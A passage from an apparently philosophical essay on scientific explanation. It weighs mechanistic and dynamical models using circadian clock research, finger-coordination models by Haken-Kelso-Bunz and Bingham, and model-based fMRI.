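Biologists still had to find out what the gene does. *Changes in abundance or structure of the per gene product*, published in 1987, compared the DNA of the mutants with that of normal flies. In the flies with short and long days, the mutation replaced one amino acid in the protein the gene codes for. In the flies without a rhythm, it made cells stop building the protein before it was complete. This suggested that the protein, which biologists call PER, controls the rhythm. The study also reported that the amount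 of PER might set the clock's pace.

### Locating the operations

Researchers studying mammals had meanwhile started instead by looking for where the clock is. They traced it to the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small structure above the point where the nerves from the two eyes meet. In mice it has about 8,000 to 10,000 neurons on each side. It receives signals from the eyes, it can sustain a rhythm by itself, and damage to it abolishes the animal's own rhythms. But knowing where the clock was did not explain how it worked.

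Researchers found the explanation inside the fly's cells. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA). The mRNA moves from the nucleus to the surrounding cytoplasm, where the cell uses it to build the protein. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash reported that the amounts of *per* mRNA and PER protein rise and fall once a day, with PER about eight hours behind. In the mutants, these molecular cycles were short, long or absent, as were the cycles in the flies' behaviour.

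Researchers had detected PER in both the nucleus and the cytoplasm. Hardin, Hall and Rosbash therefore proposed a feedback loop. The cell makes PER, and some hours later PER moves into the nucleus, where it stops the cell from copying *per*. With no new mRNA, PER levels fall. As the PER in the nucleus breaks down, the cell starts to copy the gene again.

This was a mechanism sketch, in the terms of the dispute over functional models. It identified real parts, put them in the right places and gave the time between two of the steps, but nobody knew how PER stopped the copying.

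### Goldbeter's equations

This loop might oscillate forever, but in many such loops each swing is smaller than the last until every quantity is constant. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms* that nobody can tell which will happen just by going through the steps in their head.

Even simulations could mislead. In 1965 Brian Goodwin wrote three equations for a gene whose product ends up blocking the gene. He concluded from simulations that the system would oscillate if two or three molecules had to act together to block it. Three years later J. S. Griffith found that oscillation required about nine or more molecules, a number biologists considered unrealistic.

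Albert Goldbeter adapted Goodwin's approach to the fly in 1995. His model has five variables, each the concentration of a molecule in one form or place. The cell can attach phosphate groups, which are small clusters of atoms, to PER and remove them. In the model, only PER with two phosphate groups can enter the nucleus or break down.

| Variable | What it stands for | What increases it | What decreases it |
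|---|---|---|---|
| M | *per* mRNA in the cytoplasm | Copying of the gene | Breakdown |
| P₀ | PER with no phosphate groups | Synthesis from mRNA, loss of a phosphate from P₁ | Gain of a phosphate |
| P₁ | PER with one phosphate group | Gain of a phosphate by P₀, loss of one by P₂ | Gain or loss of a phosphate |
| P₂ | PER with two phosphate groups | Gain of a phosphate by P₁, return from the nucleus | Loss of a phosphate, breakdown, entry into the nucleus |
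| N | PER in the nucleus | Entry from the cytoplasm | Return to the cytoplasm |

Each variable has an equation for how fast it changes. The equation for mRNA is:

dM/dt = vₛ × Kⁿ / (Kⁿ + Nⁿ) − vₘ × M / (Kₘ + M)

The first term is the rate at which new mRNA reaches the cytoplasm. Its maximum is vₛ, and it falls as PER builds up in the nucleus. K is the concentration of nuclear PER that halves the rate, and n is the number of PER molecules that must act together to block the gene. The second term is the rate at which mRNA breaks down. Its maximum is vₘ, and Kₘ is the concentration of mRNA at which the rate is half that maximum.

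If K is 1 and n is 4, the cell makes mRNA at 94 per cent of the maximum rate when N is 0.5, at 50 per cent when N is 1, and at only 6 per cent when N is 2. A fourfold rise in nuclear PER therefore switches the gene from almost fully on to almost fully off. Goldbeter's results depended heavily on how sharp this change was.

The simulated concentrations soon settled at fixed levels for some values of the constants. For other values, which Goldbeter argued were biologically plausible, they rose and fell every 24 hours indefinitely, and they returned to the same cycle when he started the simulation from different concentrations. Experiments had shown that mRNA and PER levels go up and down and that mutations in *per* alter the rhythm, but not that a loop like this could keep oscillating on its own.

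Goldbeter also varied the maximum rate at which PER breaks down before it enters the nucleus. Over the range in which the model oscillated, its period went from 19.3 to 64 hours. He suggested that a change in this one rate might explain the mutants with short and long days. This was only a how-possibly explanation, because the simulation did not show that the mutants differ from normal flies in this rate rather than in another.

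### What the loop was missing

PER turned out to lack the region that a protein needs to attach to DNA, so it could not block its own gene directly. Between 1995 and 2005 biologists found many more parts of the clock. In the fly, PER joins another protein, TIMELESS, and enters the nucleus only as part of this pair. Two other proteins, CLOCK and CYCLE, switch *per* on by attaching to the DNA beside it. PER and TIMELESS interfere with this attachment, so the gene switches off.

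These discoveries left the loop in place and identified what does the inhibiting. They also show that a model can produce a phenomenon without getting its mechanism right. Goldbeter had demonstrated that the loop in his model was enough to produce a 24-hour rhythm, but one of its steps was wrong. If PER does not attach to the gene, n cannot be the number of PER molecules that block it. At best, n summarises several other steps, much as the exponent in Hodgkin and Huxley's potassium equation summarised a delay. Goldbeter and others later added the new parts to their models and found that the models still oscillated and that simulated light could reset them.

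The history does not fully fit the advice to find the parts first and model them afterwards. Goodwin wrote his equations about 25 years before biologists proposed the feedback loop that Goldbeter applied them to, and that proposal was partly a guess. But biologists could test the guess by examining PER, whereas Sternberg had no object to examine when he proposed that people compare digits one at a time.

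### Returning the clock to its surroundings

In 1995 David Welsh and his colleagues separated neurons from the suprachiasmatic nucleus and recorded from them individually. Biologists had assumed that all these neurons keep the same time. Each neuron kept a rhythm, but the periods ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. A whole mouse is far more regular than that, and so is a slice of the nucleus with its neurons still connected. The loop inside the cell therefore did not explain why the animal keeps such steady time.

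The neurons seem to synchronise mainly through a hormone called VIP. About 15 per cent of them produce it, and about 60 per cent have a receptor for it. In 2005 Didier Gonze and colleagues simulated 1,000 cells, each with Goodwin's three equations, and added a term for the effect of VIP. The cells drifted out of sync, as Welsh's neurons had, when they set the strength of this effect to zero, and synchronised when they set it to 0.5.

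Another group built a model in which VIP has less effect on more distant cells, and only about 40 per cent of cells can keep a rhythm without it. When they removed VIP from the model, about 60 per cent of the cells lost their rhythm and the others drifted out of sync, which matched experiments on mice. The 60 per cent figure does little to support the model, since it follows from how the group set up the cells, but the loss of synchrony among the others is better evidence.

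The surroundings also include the rest of the body. The brain's clock now appears to be part of a network. Liver cells have a similar clock of their own, which responds to mealtimes, and clocks in other organs seem able to affect the one in the brain. Biologists had earlier pictured a chain in which the eyes set the brain's clock and that clock drives the other organs. Bechtel's *Mechanists Must be Holists Too* gives the links between the clock and the cell's metabolism as another example of why researchers cannot stop once they have taken a mechanism apart.

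### Fermentation and the right scale

A system can be taken apart in many ways, most of them useless. Wilson gives the example of dismantling an alarm clock with a hammer instead of a screwdriver. The hammer produces plenty of pieces, but they don't help explain why the clock rings every morning.

Research on fermentation in the nineteenth century shows how hard it can be to find the right pieces of a mechanism. Scientists wanted to know how sugar turns into alcohol, and Golonka and Wilson quote Bechtel's account of two approaches that failed. Physiologists divided the process into stages but described each stage as another fermentation. This scale was too high, because they were using the phenomenon to explain itself. Chemists, who knew which elements sugar and alcohol contain, worked at too low a scale when they tried to explain the change by adding and removing atoms.

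The chemists' difficulty is easy to see from the overall reaction:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

In fermentation, one molecule of sugar becomes two of alcohol and two of carbon dioxide, with the same 24 atoms on both sides of the equation. But single atoms could move in a huge number of ways to get from one arrangement to the other, and the equation gives no reason to prefer any of them. Researchers made progress when they looked for reactions between whole molecules, such as the one in which pyruvic acid, an intermediate product, loses carbon dioxide. These reactions are at the biochemical scale, which Wilson calls the grounding scale of fermentation. Researchers decide which facts about the atoms in the molecules, or the vats the yeast cells live in, matter by asking how they affect the biochemical reactions.

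The scale that grounds an explanation depends on the phenomenon and is rarely the smallest one. Biologists needed genes and proteins to explain how a single neuron keeps a daily rhythm, but they needed whole cells and the signals between them to explain why a mouse's rhythm is steadier than its neurons' rhythms. Someone who had studied only genes and proteins would have missed the second explanation, even after identifying every molecule correctly.

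### A model of the clock with no parts

Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, question whether circadian rhythms support the mechanists at all. They accept the molecular findings but argue that a dynamical model can explain the rhythms without describing a mechanism. Their model has this form:

dy/dt = g(y) + k × [x(t) − y(t − τ)]

Here x is the cycle of light and dark, y is the state of the organism, and g(y) is how y would change by itself. The last term changes y according to the difference between the light now and the organism's state a time τ ago. If this difference shrinks to zero, the organism's earlier state matches the present light, so its present state matches the light a time τ from now. With a delay of two hours, the organism would be two hours ahead of the light. It could therefore anticipate dawn without containing anything that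 represents the time of day.

In simulations, equations of this kind also adjusted gradually when the cycle of light and dark shifted, as a traveller does after a long flight. When Stepp and colleagues replaced the cycle with constant darkness, the rhythm faded, either gradually or abruptly depending on k. Rhythms in real organisms often fade in the dark too, which Stepp and colleagues see as a problem for the view that the organism has an inner clock that represents the time.

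The model can be used to answer some what-if questions about light for many organisms. But it contains nothing that corresponds to *per*, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a mutation in that gene. It also doesn't show why a rhythm fades. The individual cells might stop oscillating, or they might continue but drift out of step, and both would look the same in the whole organism. Recordings from single cells outside the brain suggest that they drift out of step.

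### The six benefits

Bechtel and Abrahamsen listed six things that a researcher can do with a mechanistic model. The circadian research provides an example of each.

| Benefit | Example |
|---|---|
| (a) Show that a mechanism is sufficient for the phenomenon | Goldbeter's loop kept up a 24-hour rhythm |
| (b) Explore a wider range of conditions than experiments allow | He varied the breakdown of PER until the period reached 64 hours |
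| (c) Find out whether a candidate part is essential | Simulated neurons drifted apart without VIP |
| (d) Explore the effects of particular kinds of damage | Researchers removed a clock protein from simulated mouse neurons |
| (e) Explain how coordinated behaviour arises when simpler mechanisms are linked | 1,000 simulated cells with different periods synchronised |
| (f) Explore what happens when the relations between mechanisms change | Researchers compared different patterns of connection between the cells |

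The example of damage comes from *A Coupled Stochastic Model Explains Differences*, which deals with two similar proteins in mice, CRY1 and CRY2. Removing one has a different effect from removing the other, but the simulations showed that the proteins need not differ in function. Cells make more CRY1 than CRY2, so a cell without CRY1 may have too little of the two proteins combined to keep a rhythm going. When such cells are connected, signals through VIP can restore the rhythm. Psychologists similarly inferred different functions from different effects of damage when they divided memory on the evidence of H.M. and K.F.

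Wilson grants functional models the first four benefits and reserves the last two for mechanistic ones. The circadian case supports him only in part, because he concedes rather too much to functional models. One can certainly do something like (a) to (d) with a functional model. Kruschke ran ALCOVE on items that nobody had tested on people, and Joanisse and Seidenberg damaged parts of a network to see how the damage would affect its handling of verbs. But these simulations showed what was sufficient or essential in the model. To find out whether a particular protein is essential to a fly, or what a particular injury will do to a person, one also needs to know what the elements of the model stand for.

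The last two benefits seem to depend less on real parts than Bechtel suggests. In 1967 Arthur Winfree studied linked oscillators with different natural speeds, without modelling what they were made of. He found that each oscillator runs at its own speed when the connections are weak, that groups begin to synchronise once the connections pass a certain strength, and that all the oscillators synchronise when the connections are strong enough. Gonze's simulated cells were only slightly more realistic, since Goodwin had written the equations long before anyone knew the parts of the clock. In 2018 Bechtel described circadian research in which a general design principle, rather than the detailed model of the mechanism, explained why the clock has a certain feature.

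Herzel, Lilienthal and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical chronobiology of circadian timing*, say that general oscillator theory is central to explaining how clocks synchronise and how light sets them, but warn that its abstractions can hide important biological differences. In flies, for example, the protein CRY helps light reset the clock by breaking down TIMELESS. In mammals, CRY has replaced TIMELESS as PER's partner in the feedback loop. The same abstract oscillator could represent both clocks, but a drug that blocked CRY would interfere with how the fly clock resets and how the mammalian clock runs.

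## Two models of how people coordinate rhythmic movements

Psychologists also use oscillators to describe movement. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published a model of how people move two fingers at once. It has a single equation, which describes the relation between the fingers, and no term for a muscle or a nerve cell. Geoffrey Bingham later modelled the same behaviour with an equation for each limb and a term for what the person perceives. Both models reproduce the main finding, so comparing them can show what a model gains by representing the parts of the system.

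### Kelso's finger experiments

People can wag both index fingers steadily in two ways without practice. In in-phase movement, both fingers point inward together and then outward together. In antiphase movement, they stay roughly parallel, like the windscreen wipers on most cars. Researchers describe the pattern by its relative phase, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. A full cycle is 360°, so the relative phase is 0° for in-phase movement and 180° for antiphase movement. At 90°, one finger is a quarter of a cycle ahead.

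In *Another Timing Variable Composed of State Variables*, Bingham summarises what Kelso and his colleagues found. People prefer to move at about one cycle per second (1 Hz), and at that rate they can maintain either in-phase or antiphase movement. If they follow metronomes, they can produce other relative phases on average, but their timing varies a lot. As they speed up, antiphase movement becomes much more variable, while in-phase movement does not. If told not to correct any change, they switch from antiphase to in-phase movement at about 3 to 4 Hz, and the variability drops. They don't tend to switch from in-phase to antiphase.

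Golonka and Wilson report that the effect also occurs when a person coordinates one hand with a moving display on a screen, but the switch comes at a lower frequency, about 1.5 Hz. With training, people can learn other patterns, as jazz drummers do.

### The Haken-Kelso-Bunz equation

The model has one variable, the relative phase φ. Haken, Kelso and Bunz described how stable each relative phase is with a potential, which one can picture as a landscape of hills and valleys:

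V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

The relative phase moves downhill, at a rate equal to the slope. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, gives the resulting equation of motion:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here a and b are positive numbers, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. Since sin 2φ equals 2 sin φ cos φ, one can rewrite the equation as:

dφ/dt = −sin φ × (a + 4b cos φ)

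The relative phase stays constant where the right-hand side is zero. This happens at 0° and 180°, where sin φ is zero, and wherever cos φ = −a/4b.

Antiphase movement is stable if a small error ψ in the relative phase, φ = 180° + ψ, shrinks over time. For small ψ (in radians), sin φ is approximately −ψ and cos φ is approximately −1, so dψ/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ψ. The error shrinks while b/a is greater than 1/4 and grows when b/a is smaller. Near 0° the same steps give dψ/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ψ, so in-phase movement is stable at every speed.

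The remaining points, where cos φ = −a/4b, are the hilltops between the valleys. If b/a is 1, cos φ is −1/4, so the hilltops are at about 104° on either side of zero. They would be at 90°, where Wilson places the unstable point, only if a were zero. As the fingers speed up, the hilltops move towards 180° and meet there when b/a reaches 1/4.

| b/a | Unstable points | Depth of the valley at 0° | Depth of the valley at 180° |
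|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±104° | 3.13a | 1.13a |
| 0.5 | ±120° | 2.25a | 0.25a |
| 0.3 | ±146° | 2.02a | 0.02a |
| 0.25 | None (merged at 180°) | 2.00a | 0 |

The model also includes random disturbances. As the antiphase valley gets shallower, these become more likely to knock the fingers out of it, so people can switch before b/a reaches 1/4.

The model also predicts two less obvious effects, both of which experimenters have observed. People who have switched to in-phase movement should not switch back when they slow down, because the valley at 0° never disappears. And as the switch approaches, people should recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. In the model, for a given value of a, the error near 180° shrinks at one-fifteenth the rate when b/a is 0.3 as when it is 1.

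### Whether such a model explains

Anthony Chemero, Michael Silberstein, Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey think that dynamical models like this one can explain without describing a mechanism. Van Eck (2018) reports in *Rethinking the explanatory power of dynamical models in cognitive science* that Stepp, Chemero and Turvey base this view on the models' ability to predict, to support claims about what would happen in other conditions, and to unify different phenomena. The finger model does well on all three. For example, it predicts that the fingers will return to a stable pattern if someone pushes one of them off course. Researchers have applied versions of it to how animals walk, how people speak and how two people coordinate with each other. Chemero also values it as a guide to discovery.

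Kaplan and Craver replied that a model can do these things and still only redescribe the phenomenon. Nolen (2013), in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation*, sums up the charge as writing a "mathematical biography" of a system. Relative phase and the ratio b/a describe the movement, but neither stands for a part of whatever produces it, so the model fails the 3M requirement. Kaplan and Craver used the familiar barometer example to show that prediction is not enough for explanation. They added that irrelevant details make an explanation worse without making a prediction less accurate.

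Nolen answers that such everyday examples look very different from a scientific model that fits one set of data and then predicts another. This is a reasonable point about the barometer, but Hodgkin and Huxley's formulas for the membrane also made impressive predictions without explaining why its permeability changes.

Zednik objects more specifically that the finger model can be used to answer some what-if questions but does not explain why its equation holds, or when it would stop holding. The equation applies to fingers because two moving fingers act as linked oscillators, but the equation itself does not show this. A description of the nerves, muscles and joints involved probably would.

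Kaplan and Craver pointed out that Kelso went on to study the brain activity behind these movements, and took this as a sign that he had come to see the importance of mechanisms. Lamb and Chemero (2014), in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, reply that the later work is dynamical too. It treats the cortex as a continuous sheet in which activity spreads in waves. Three regions connect to the outside: one receives a sound, one drives the finger, and one responds to the finger's movement. Lamb and Chemero compare them to three drops falling into a puddle at once, since nobody could work out the ripples from one drop without considering the others. They conclude that the system does not divide into separate parts, and that the model is therefore not mechanistic.

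This argument depends on a strict idea of what a part is. In the body clock, *per* mRNA and PER protein also depend on each other, yet mechanists regard the clock as one of their best examples. The cortical model assigns tasks to particular regions, which looks a lot like localisation. Lamb and Chemero show that Kelso need not have changed his mind about explanation. But this does not settle whether the finger equation explains anything, and they say they are not fully defending the claim that it does.

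### Bingham's model of a single limb

Bingham wanted every term in his model to stand for something in the person moving. He started with a single limb. In studies from 1987 and 1991, Bruce Kay and his colleagues asked people to move one limb rhythmically at different frequencies, or briefly pushed the limb while it was moving. After a push, the limb soon returned to its usual cycle of positions and speeds, called a limit cycle. But it was then at a different point in the cycle than it would have been without the push. This suggests that the limb was not following a clock, which would have brought it back on schedule. At higher frequencies, people also made smaller movements but reached higher top speeds.

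Kay and his colleagues fitted these results with an equation that combines two standard oscillators, but Bingham objected that nobody knew what some of its terms stood for in a real limb. He preferred a model by the physiologist Anatol Feldman, in which muscles and reflexes together make a joint behave like a spring with friction. The nervous system moves the limb by changing the position at which the spring would come to rest.

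A spring with friction soon stops unless something drives it. If the driving force followed a clock, the limb would keep to the clock's schedule after a push. Bingham therefore made the force depend on the limb's own phase, meaning its perceived place in its cycle:

ẍ + bẋ + kx = c sin φ, where φ = arctan(ẋₙ/x) and ẋₙ = ẋ/√k

In this equation, x is the limb's position, ẋ its velocity and ẍ its acceleration. The constant k is the stiffness, b is the friction (unrelated to the b in the finger equation), and c is the strength of the driving force, which depends on k. The angle φ is now the phase of one limb, not the relative phase of two.

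The force always acts in the direction the limb is already moving, like a well-timed push on a swing. Friction removes as much energy as the force adds when the size of the movement, from its centre to either end, is c/(b√k). Larger movements shrink towards this size and smaller ones grow towards it, so the model has a limit cycle.

The top speed is c/b. To double the frequency, the person has to make the limb four times as stiff. If c also rises by half, the movement shrinks by a quarter and the top speed rises by half. So the model can match the changes in size and speed that Kay and his colleagues observed only if c increases with stiffness at a suitable rate. Bingham had to choose how c depends on stiffness, so the match is less impressive than it first seems.

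Bingham's model did not match one result at first. People's limbs ended up further ahead in the cycle after any push, even one that had held them back, whereas the model fell behind after a push that held it back. Following a suggestion by Kay and his colleagues, Bingham made the model's limb stiffen briefly whenever it left its usual cycle, and the model then behaved much as people do. Stiffening is a plausible response, but he added it to fit this result, so the result cannot also count as a test of it.

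### What people perceive

Bingham also had to find out what connects the two limbs. In 1990 Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Turvey showed that the same pattern appears when two people each move a limb and watch each other. Their limbs share no nerves or muscles, so the connection must be visual.

Zaal, Bingham and Schmidt (2000), in *Visual Perception of Mean Relative Phase and Phase Variability*, studied perception in observers who were not moving. The observers watched two circles on a screen move from side to side, or grow and shrink as if approaching and receding. They judged either the relative phase of the circles or how much it varied.

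Bingham and David Collins later repeated this kind of experiment at 1, 2 and 3 Hz, with groups of ten people rating the displays on a ten-point scale. Their ratings of relative phase were accurate on average but much less consistent at 90° than at 0°. When they rated variability, people judged 0° the steadiest, 180° less steady and 90° the least steady, even when the displays were perfectly regular. Faster displays looked more variable at every relative phase except 0°. People who were only watching therefore had trouble with the same patterns as people who were moving. Wilson and his colleagues found something similar in 2003 when they moved people's limbs for them and asked how variable the movement felt.

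Bingham tested whether people attend only to the ends of each movement, where the limbs turn round. He made the motion irregular except in a 100-millisecond window around each end. At 180°, people still noticed the irregularity. Leaving the motion regular around its top speed instead made no difference, apparently because motion at that point already looks irregular. He concluded that people use the whole movement, but perceive relative phase less clearly when the two velocities differ greatly.

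### Connecting the two limbs

In the full model, the phase of each limb drives the other, and a term P represents whether the person perceives the limbs as moving in the same direction:

ẍ₁ + bẋ₁ + kx₁ = c sin(φ₂) × P₁₂  
ẍ₂ + bẋ₂ + kx₂ = c sin(φ₁) × P₂₁  
Pᵢⱼ = sgn[sin(φ₁) sin(φ₂) + α(ẋᵢ − ẋⱼ)Nₜ]

The function sgn gives +1 if the expression in brackets is positive and −1 if it is negative. Nₜ is random noise, and α sets its strength. Without the noise, P would be +1 whenever the limbs move in the same direction and −1 whenever they move in opposite directions.

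At 0°, both limbs have the same phase and P is +1, so each limb gets the same push as it would by itself. At 180°, sin(φ₂) is the negative of sin(φ₁) and P is −1, so the minus signs cancel and each limb again gets that same push. At other relative phases, the pushes come at the wrong times and shift the limbs towards 0° or 180°.

The model treats 0° and 180° differently only because of the noise, which grows with the difference in velocity between the limbs. At 0° the velocities are equal, so there is no noise. At 180° the difference is up to twice the speed of either limb, and it increases as the limbs speed up. The added noise gives P the wrong sign more often, so the force more often pushes a limb against its own motion. When Bingham started the model at 180° and 1 Hz and gradually raised the frequency, it became more variable and switched to 0° at about 4 Hz.

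The same term accounts for people's judgements. Bingham modelled a rating of relative phase as the average of P over two seconds, and a rating of variability as the average squared difference between P and its mean. The values without noise are as follows.

| Relative phase | Time in the same direction | Average of P | Variability of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | 75% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
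| 90° | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | 25% | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 180° | 0% | −1 | 0 |

The average of P falls linearly as relative phase increases. People's ratings rose linearly because their scale ran from 1 for 0° to 10 for 180°, so the two match once the scale is reversed. The variability of P is greatest at 90°. With noise, it becomes greater at 180° than at 0°, especially at high frequencies.

Kay and his colleagues had already linked two of their own oscillators in a way that switched between 3 and 4 Hz, so reproducing the switch does not favour Bingham's model over its rivals. The model's advantage is that it covers both moving and judging, and that researchers can test its terms separately.

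### Experiments on seeing and moving

Wilson, Collins and Bingham (2005), in *Perceptual coupling in rhythmic movement coordination*, tested whether what people see affects how steadily they move. They changed the visual feedback so that the relative phase on the screen differed from that of the movement. People moved more steadily at several difficult relative phases when the screen showed 0°, and less steadily when it showed something else. This is strong evidence that perception helps produce the pattern, because the experimenters changed what people saw while asking for the same movement.

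Wilson, Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2010), in *Perceptual Learning Immediately Yields New Stable Motor Coordination*, trained people to recognise a relative phase of 90°. The participants then got better at moving at 90° without having practised the movement. A 2015 study found that practising the movement also improved perception.

The evidence about speed is less consistent. In one experiment, people tracked a moving target with one hand, and changing the relative velocity did not affect how much their relative phase varied, which contradicts Bingham's noise term. Winona Snapp-Childs, Wilson and Bingham reported in 2011 that relative velocity does affect this variability. This disagreement matters because the noise term separates 0° from 180° in the model.

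### A failed prediction about learning

The best-known evidence against the older model concerns learning. In 1994 Pier-Giorgio Zanone and Kelso predicted that people would find it harder to learn a relative phase near 0°, such as 30°, than one equally near 180°, such as 150°, because the valley at 0° is deeper and steeper and should interfere more with a new pattern nearby. When b/a is 1, for instance, the relative phase in the equation moves from 30° towards 0° at a rate of about 2.2a, but from 150° towards 180° at only about 1.2a.

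Fontaine and colleagues (1997) and Wenderoth and colleagues (2002) found the opposite, that people learned patterns near 0° more easily. Wenderoth and her colleagues suggested that people can tell 30° from 0° quite well but have more trouble telling 150° from 180°. In Bingham's model, this is because there is much more noise at 150°, where the greatest difference in velocity between the limbs is nearly twice the top speed of one limb. At 30°, the greatest difference is about half that top speed.

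Wilson takes the failure to show that the older model describes coordination without explaining it. In his view, researchers describe 0° as a deep valley because it is easy, so the valley doesn't explain why it is easy.

But the failed prediction does not refute the equation. The equation describes people who have not learned a new pattern, and it contains no term for learning. To make their prediction, Zanone and Kelso also had to assume that a new pattern is harder to learn the more strongly an existing one attracts the fingers. That assumption could be false even if the equation is right about untrained people, and the equation's predictions about switching still hold. The failure counts more against Chemero's claim that the model guides discovery, because the model led researchers to a new question and they got the wrong answer.

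Bingham's original model did not include learning either, so its supporters also had to extend it. They reasoned that if people have trouble moving at 90° because the relative direction keeps changing, they might learn to do it by using other information. The experiments suggest that they use relative position, meaning where one limb is in relation to the other. Herth and colleagues built learning into the model in 2021. According to Wilson, their version still contains only real parts and processes, and makes predictions that nobody has yet tested. Those predictions will be a better test of the model than the learning results, which researchers already had when they built this version.

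### Is a perceived direction a real part?

Golonka and Wilson present Bingham's model as a mechanistic explanation at the scale of behaviour. The limb is the easier part of the model to defend because it has a location, researchers can push it, and there is physiological evidence that the nervous system controls it roughly as Feldman proposed.

P is harder to classify because it combines the limbs' relative direction with the person's perception of it. An experimenter can measure whether two limbs are moving in the same direction without asking anyone. Perceiving the direction is something the person does, and the noise in the model is noise in this perception. In ordinary mechanistic terms, P therefore represents an operation rather than a part, and the model does not identify what in the nervous system carries it out.

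Perceived direction does fairly well on Craver's four signs that a part is real. The same pattern of judgements appears with sight and touch, and changing what people see changes how they move. But the evidence that people use direction in particular comes mostly from ruling out alternatives. In 2008 Wilson and Bingham disrupted the relative speed, frequency and position of moving dots one at a time. For most people this only made the judgements noisier. They couldn't disrupt relative direction in the same way, because that stopped the dots from moving in a coordinated rhythm. Three participants did seem to rely on relative position at 0° and 180°, as did everyone who had learned to perceive 90°, so the part can differ between people and change with training.

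The meaning of "the same direction" is also not entirely clear. Two fingers in phase both move inward and then both outward, so they move in opposite directions in space. For a person's own fingers, the relevant direction must be relative to the middle of the body. Experiments that separate the two kinds of direction have found that direction relative to the body matters more, perhaps because of how people feel their limbs move. For two dots on a screen, however, the relevant direction is the one in space.

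Wilson thinks researchers can stop at this scale to explain why people find some patterns easier than others. That seems right, just as a biologist can explain why a mouse's rhythm is steady without describing every protein. Researchers would have to study a lower level to explain why high relative speed makes direction hard to perceive. But if perceiving a direction is real enough for a mechanistic model, it is hard to dismiss the attention weights in ALCOVE just because nobody has located them in the brain. The main difference is that an experimenter can measure the direction of a movement directly but has to infer an attention weight from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

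### Two ways of classifying the models

Zednik classifies the finger model as a covering-law explanation, because one deduces the movement from a general regularity and the starting conditions. He denies that all dynamical models are like this, because the type of explanation depends on what the terms in the equations represent. One of his examples is Randall Beer's simulation of an agent with 14 artificial neurons that moves sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Beer explained the agent's behaviour by treating the agent and its surroundings as two linked parts and working out how each affects the other. Zednik counts this explanation as mechanistic, even though one of the parts is outside the agent. By the same reasoning, he would have to count Bingham's model as mechanistic too.

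In *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, Gervais (2015) argues that a model can belong to both categories at once. Bingham's model supports this view, since one can deduce the switch from its equations and its terms also represent limbs and perception. Gervais adds that a dynamical model with no parts can still provide understanding if scientists can see its consequences without exact calculation. The valleys in the finger model make this possible, because anyone can see that a shallow valley is easy to leave. Van Eck objects that a wrong model gives wrong understanding, and Zanone and Kelso's prediction is an example of how a vivid picture can mislead.

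In van Eck's own view, some dynamical models explain causally without describing a mechanism. They specify a main cause and the conditions under which it makes a difference. His example is a model by Esther Thelen and her colleagues of a mistake that infants make between 7 and 12 months of age. After watching someone hide a toy in a new place, the infants still reach for it where they found it before. In the model, the main cause is the memory of earlier reaches. Whether it leads to the mistake depends on conditions such as how distinct the hiding places look and whether the infant is sitting or standing.

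The finger model fits this scheme only partly. Speeding up makes people switch patterns, so frequency makes a difference, and van Eck notes that Erik Weber and colleagues count the model as a causal explanation. It can therefore explain why a person switched at a particular moment, much as the gas law can help explain why a heated balloon popped. But it does not identify what connects the fingers, or why speeding up affects one pattern more than the other.

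Bingham's model would probably count as mechanistic by van Eck's criteria. Van Eck uses Craver's two-way test to distinguish a mechanism's parts from outside conditions. An infant's posture affects her reaching, but her reaching does not change her posture, so posture is an outside condition. Relative direction passes the test, because what people perceive affects how their limbs move, and those movements determine what there is to perceive.

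## Finding cognitive mechanisms in the brain and in behaviour

Bingham's model identifies parts of a mechanism without examining the brain. Most people who want cognitive science to become mechanistic would start with the brain, and propose joining psychology to neuroscience so that the elements of cognitive models stand for things in it. Golonka and Wilson instead propose starting with the perceptual information that guides action, and using what they learn from it to interpret the brain.

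### Joining psychology to neuroscience

In *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, Boone and Piccinini (2015) argue that cognitive neuroscience has broken with traditional cognitive science, which treated its explanations as separate from mechanistic ones. They keep the psychologist's notions of representation and computation but place both inside multilevel neural mechanisms. Piccinini turned this view into advice in *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020), asking anyone who proposes a computation to try to show how neural processes may carry it out, as far as current neuroscience makes that plausible (quoted in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*).

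Bechtel similarly treats a proposed match between a mental operation and a brain area as a working hypothesis. As researchers learn more, they can revise their account of either the operation or the brain area.

For a long time, psychology and neuroscience tested their ideas separately. Povich writes in *Model-based Cognitive Neuroscience* that psychologists tested models of cognition against behaviour, while neuroscientists used statistics to link brain activity to behaviour without modelling the steps in between. They could report that a brain area was active during a task, but not what it was doing. An early exception was a 1988 brain-imaging study of how people process single words, in which the results favoured a parallel model over a serial one.

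### Looking for a model's hidden variables

Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, recommends a method that begins with a functional model. The model must contain variables that come between what a person sees and what she does, such as how strongly a picture matches something in her memory. Researchers fit the model to people's behaviour, run it through the same trials, and record the values of these variables on each trial. They also scan people's brains during the task with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen.

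These changes lag a few seconds behind the activity of nerve cells, so the researchers spread each trial's value over the seconds that follow. For each small block of brain, they then fit an equation of this kind:

y(t) = β₀ + β₁ Σᵢ h(t − tᵢ) + β₂ Σᵢ mᵢ h(t − tᵢ) + noise

Here y(t) is the signal at time t, tᵢ is the time of trial i, and mᵢ is the value of the model's variable on that trial. The function h is the typical rise and fall of blood oxygen after a brief burst of activity. β₁ is the part of the response that is the same on every trial, and β₂ measures how much the response grows with the model's variable. If β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 0.5, the response is 1.1 times h on a trial where m is 0.2, and 1.4 times h on a trial where m is 0.8.

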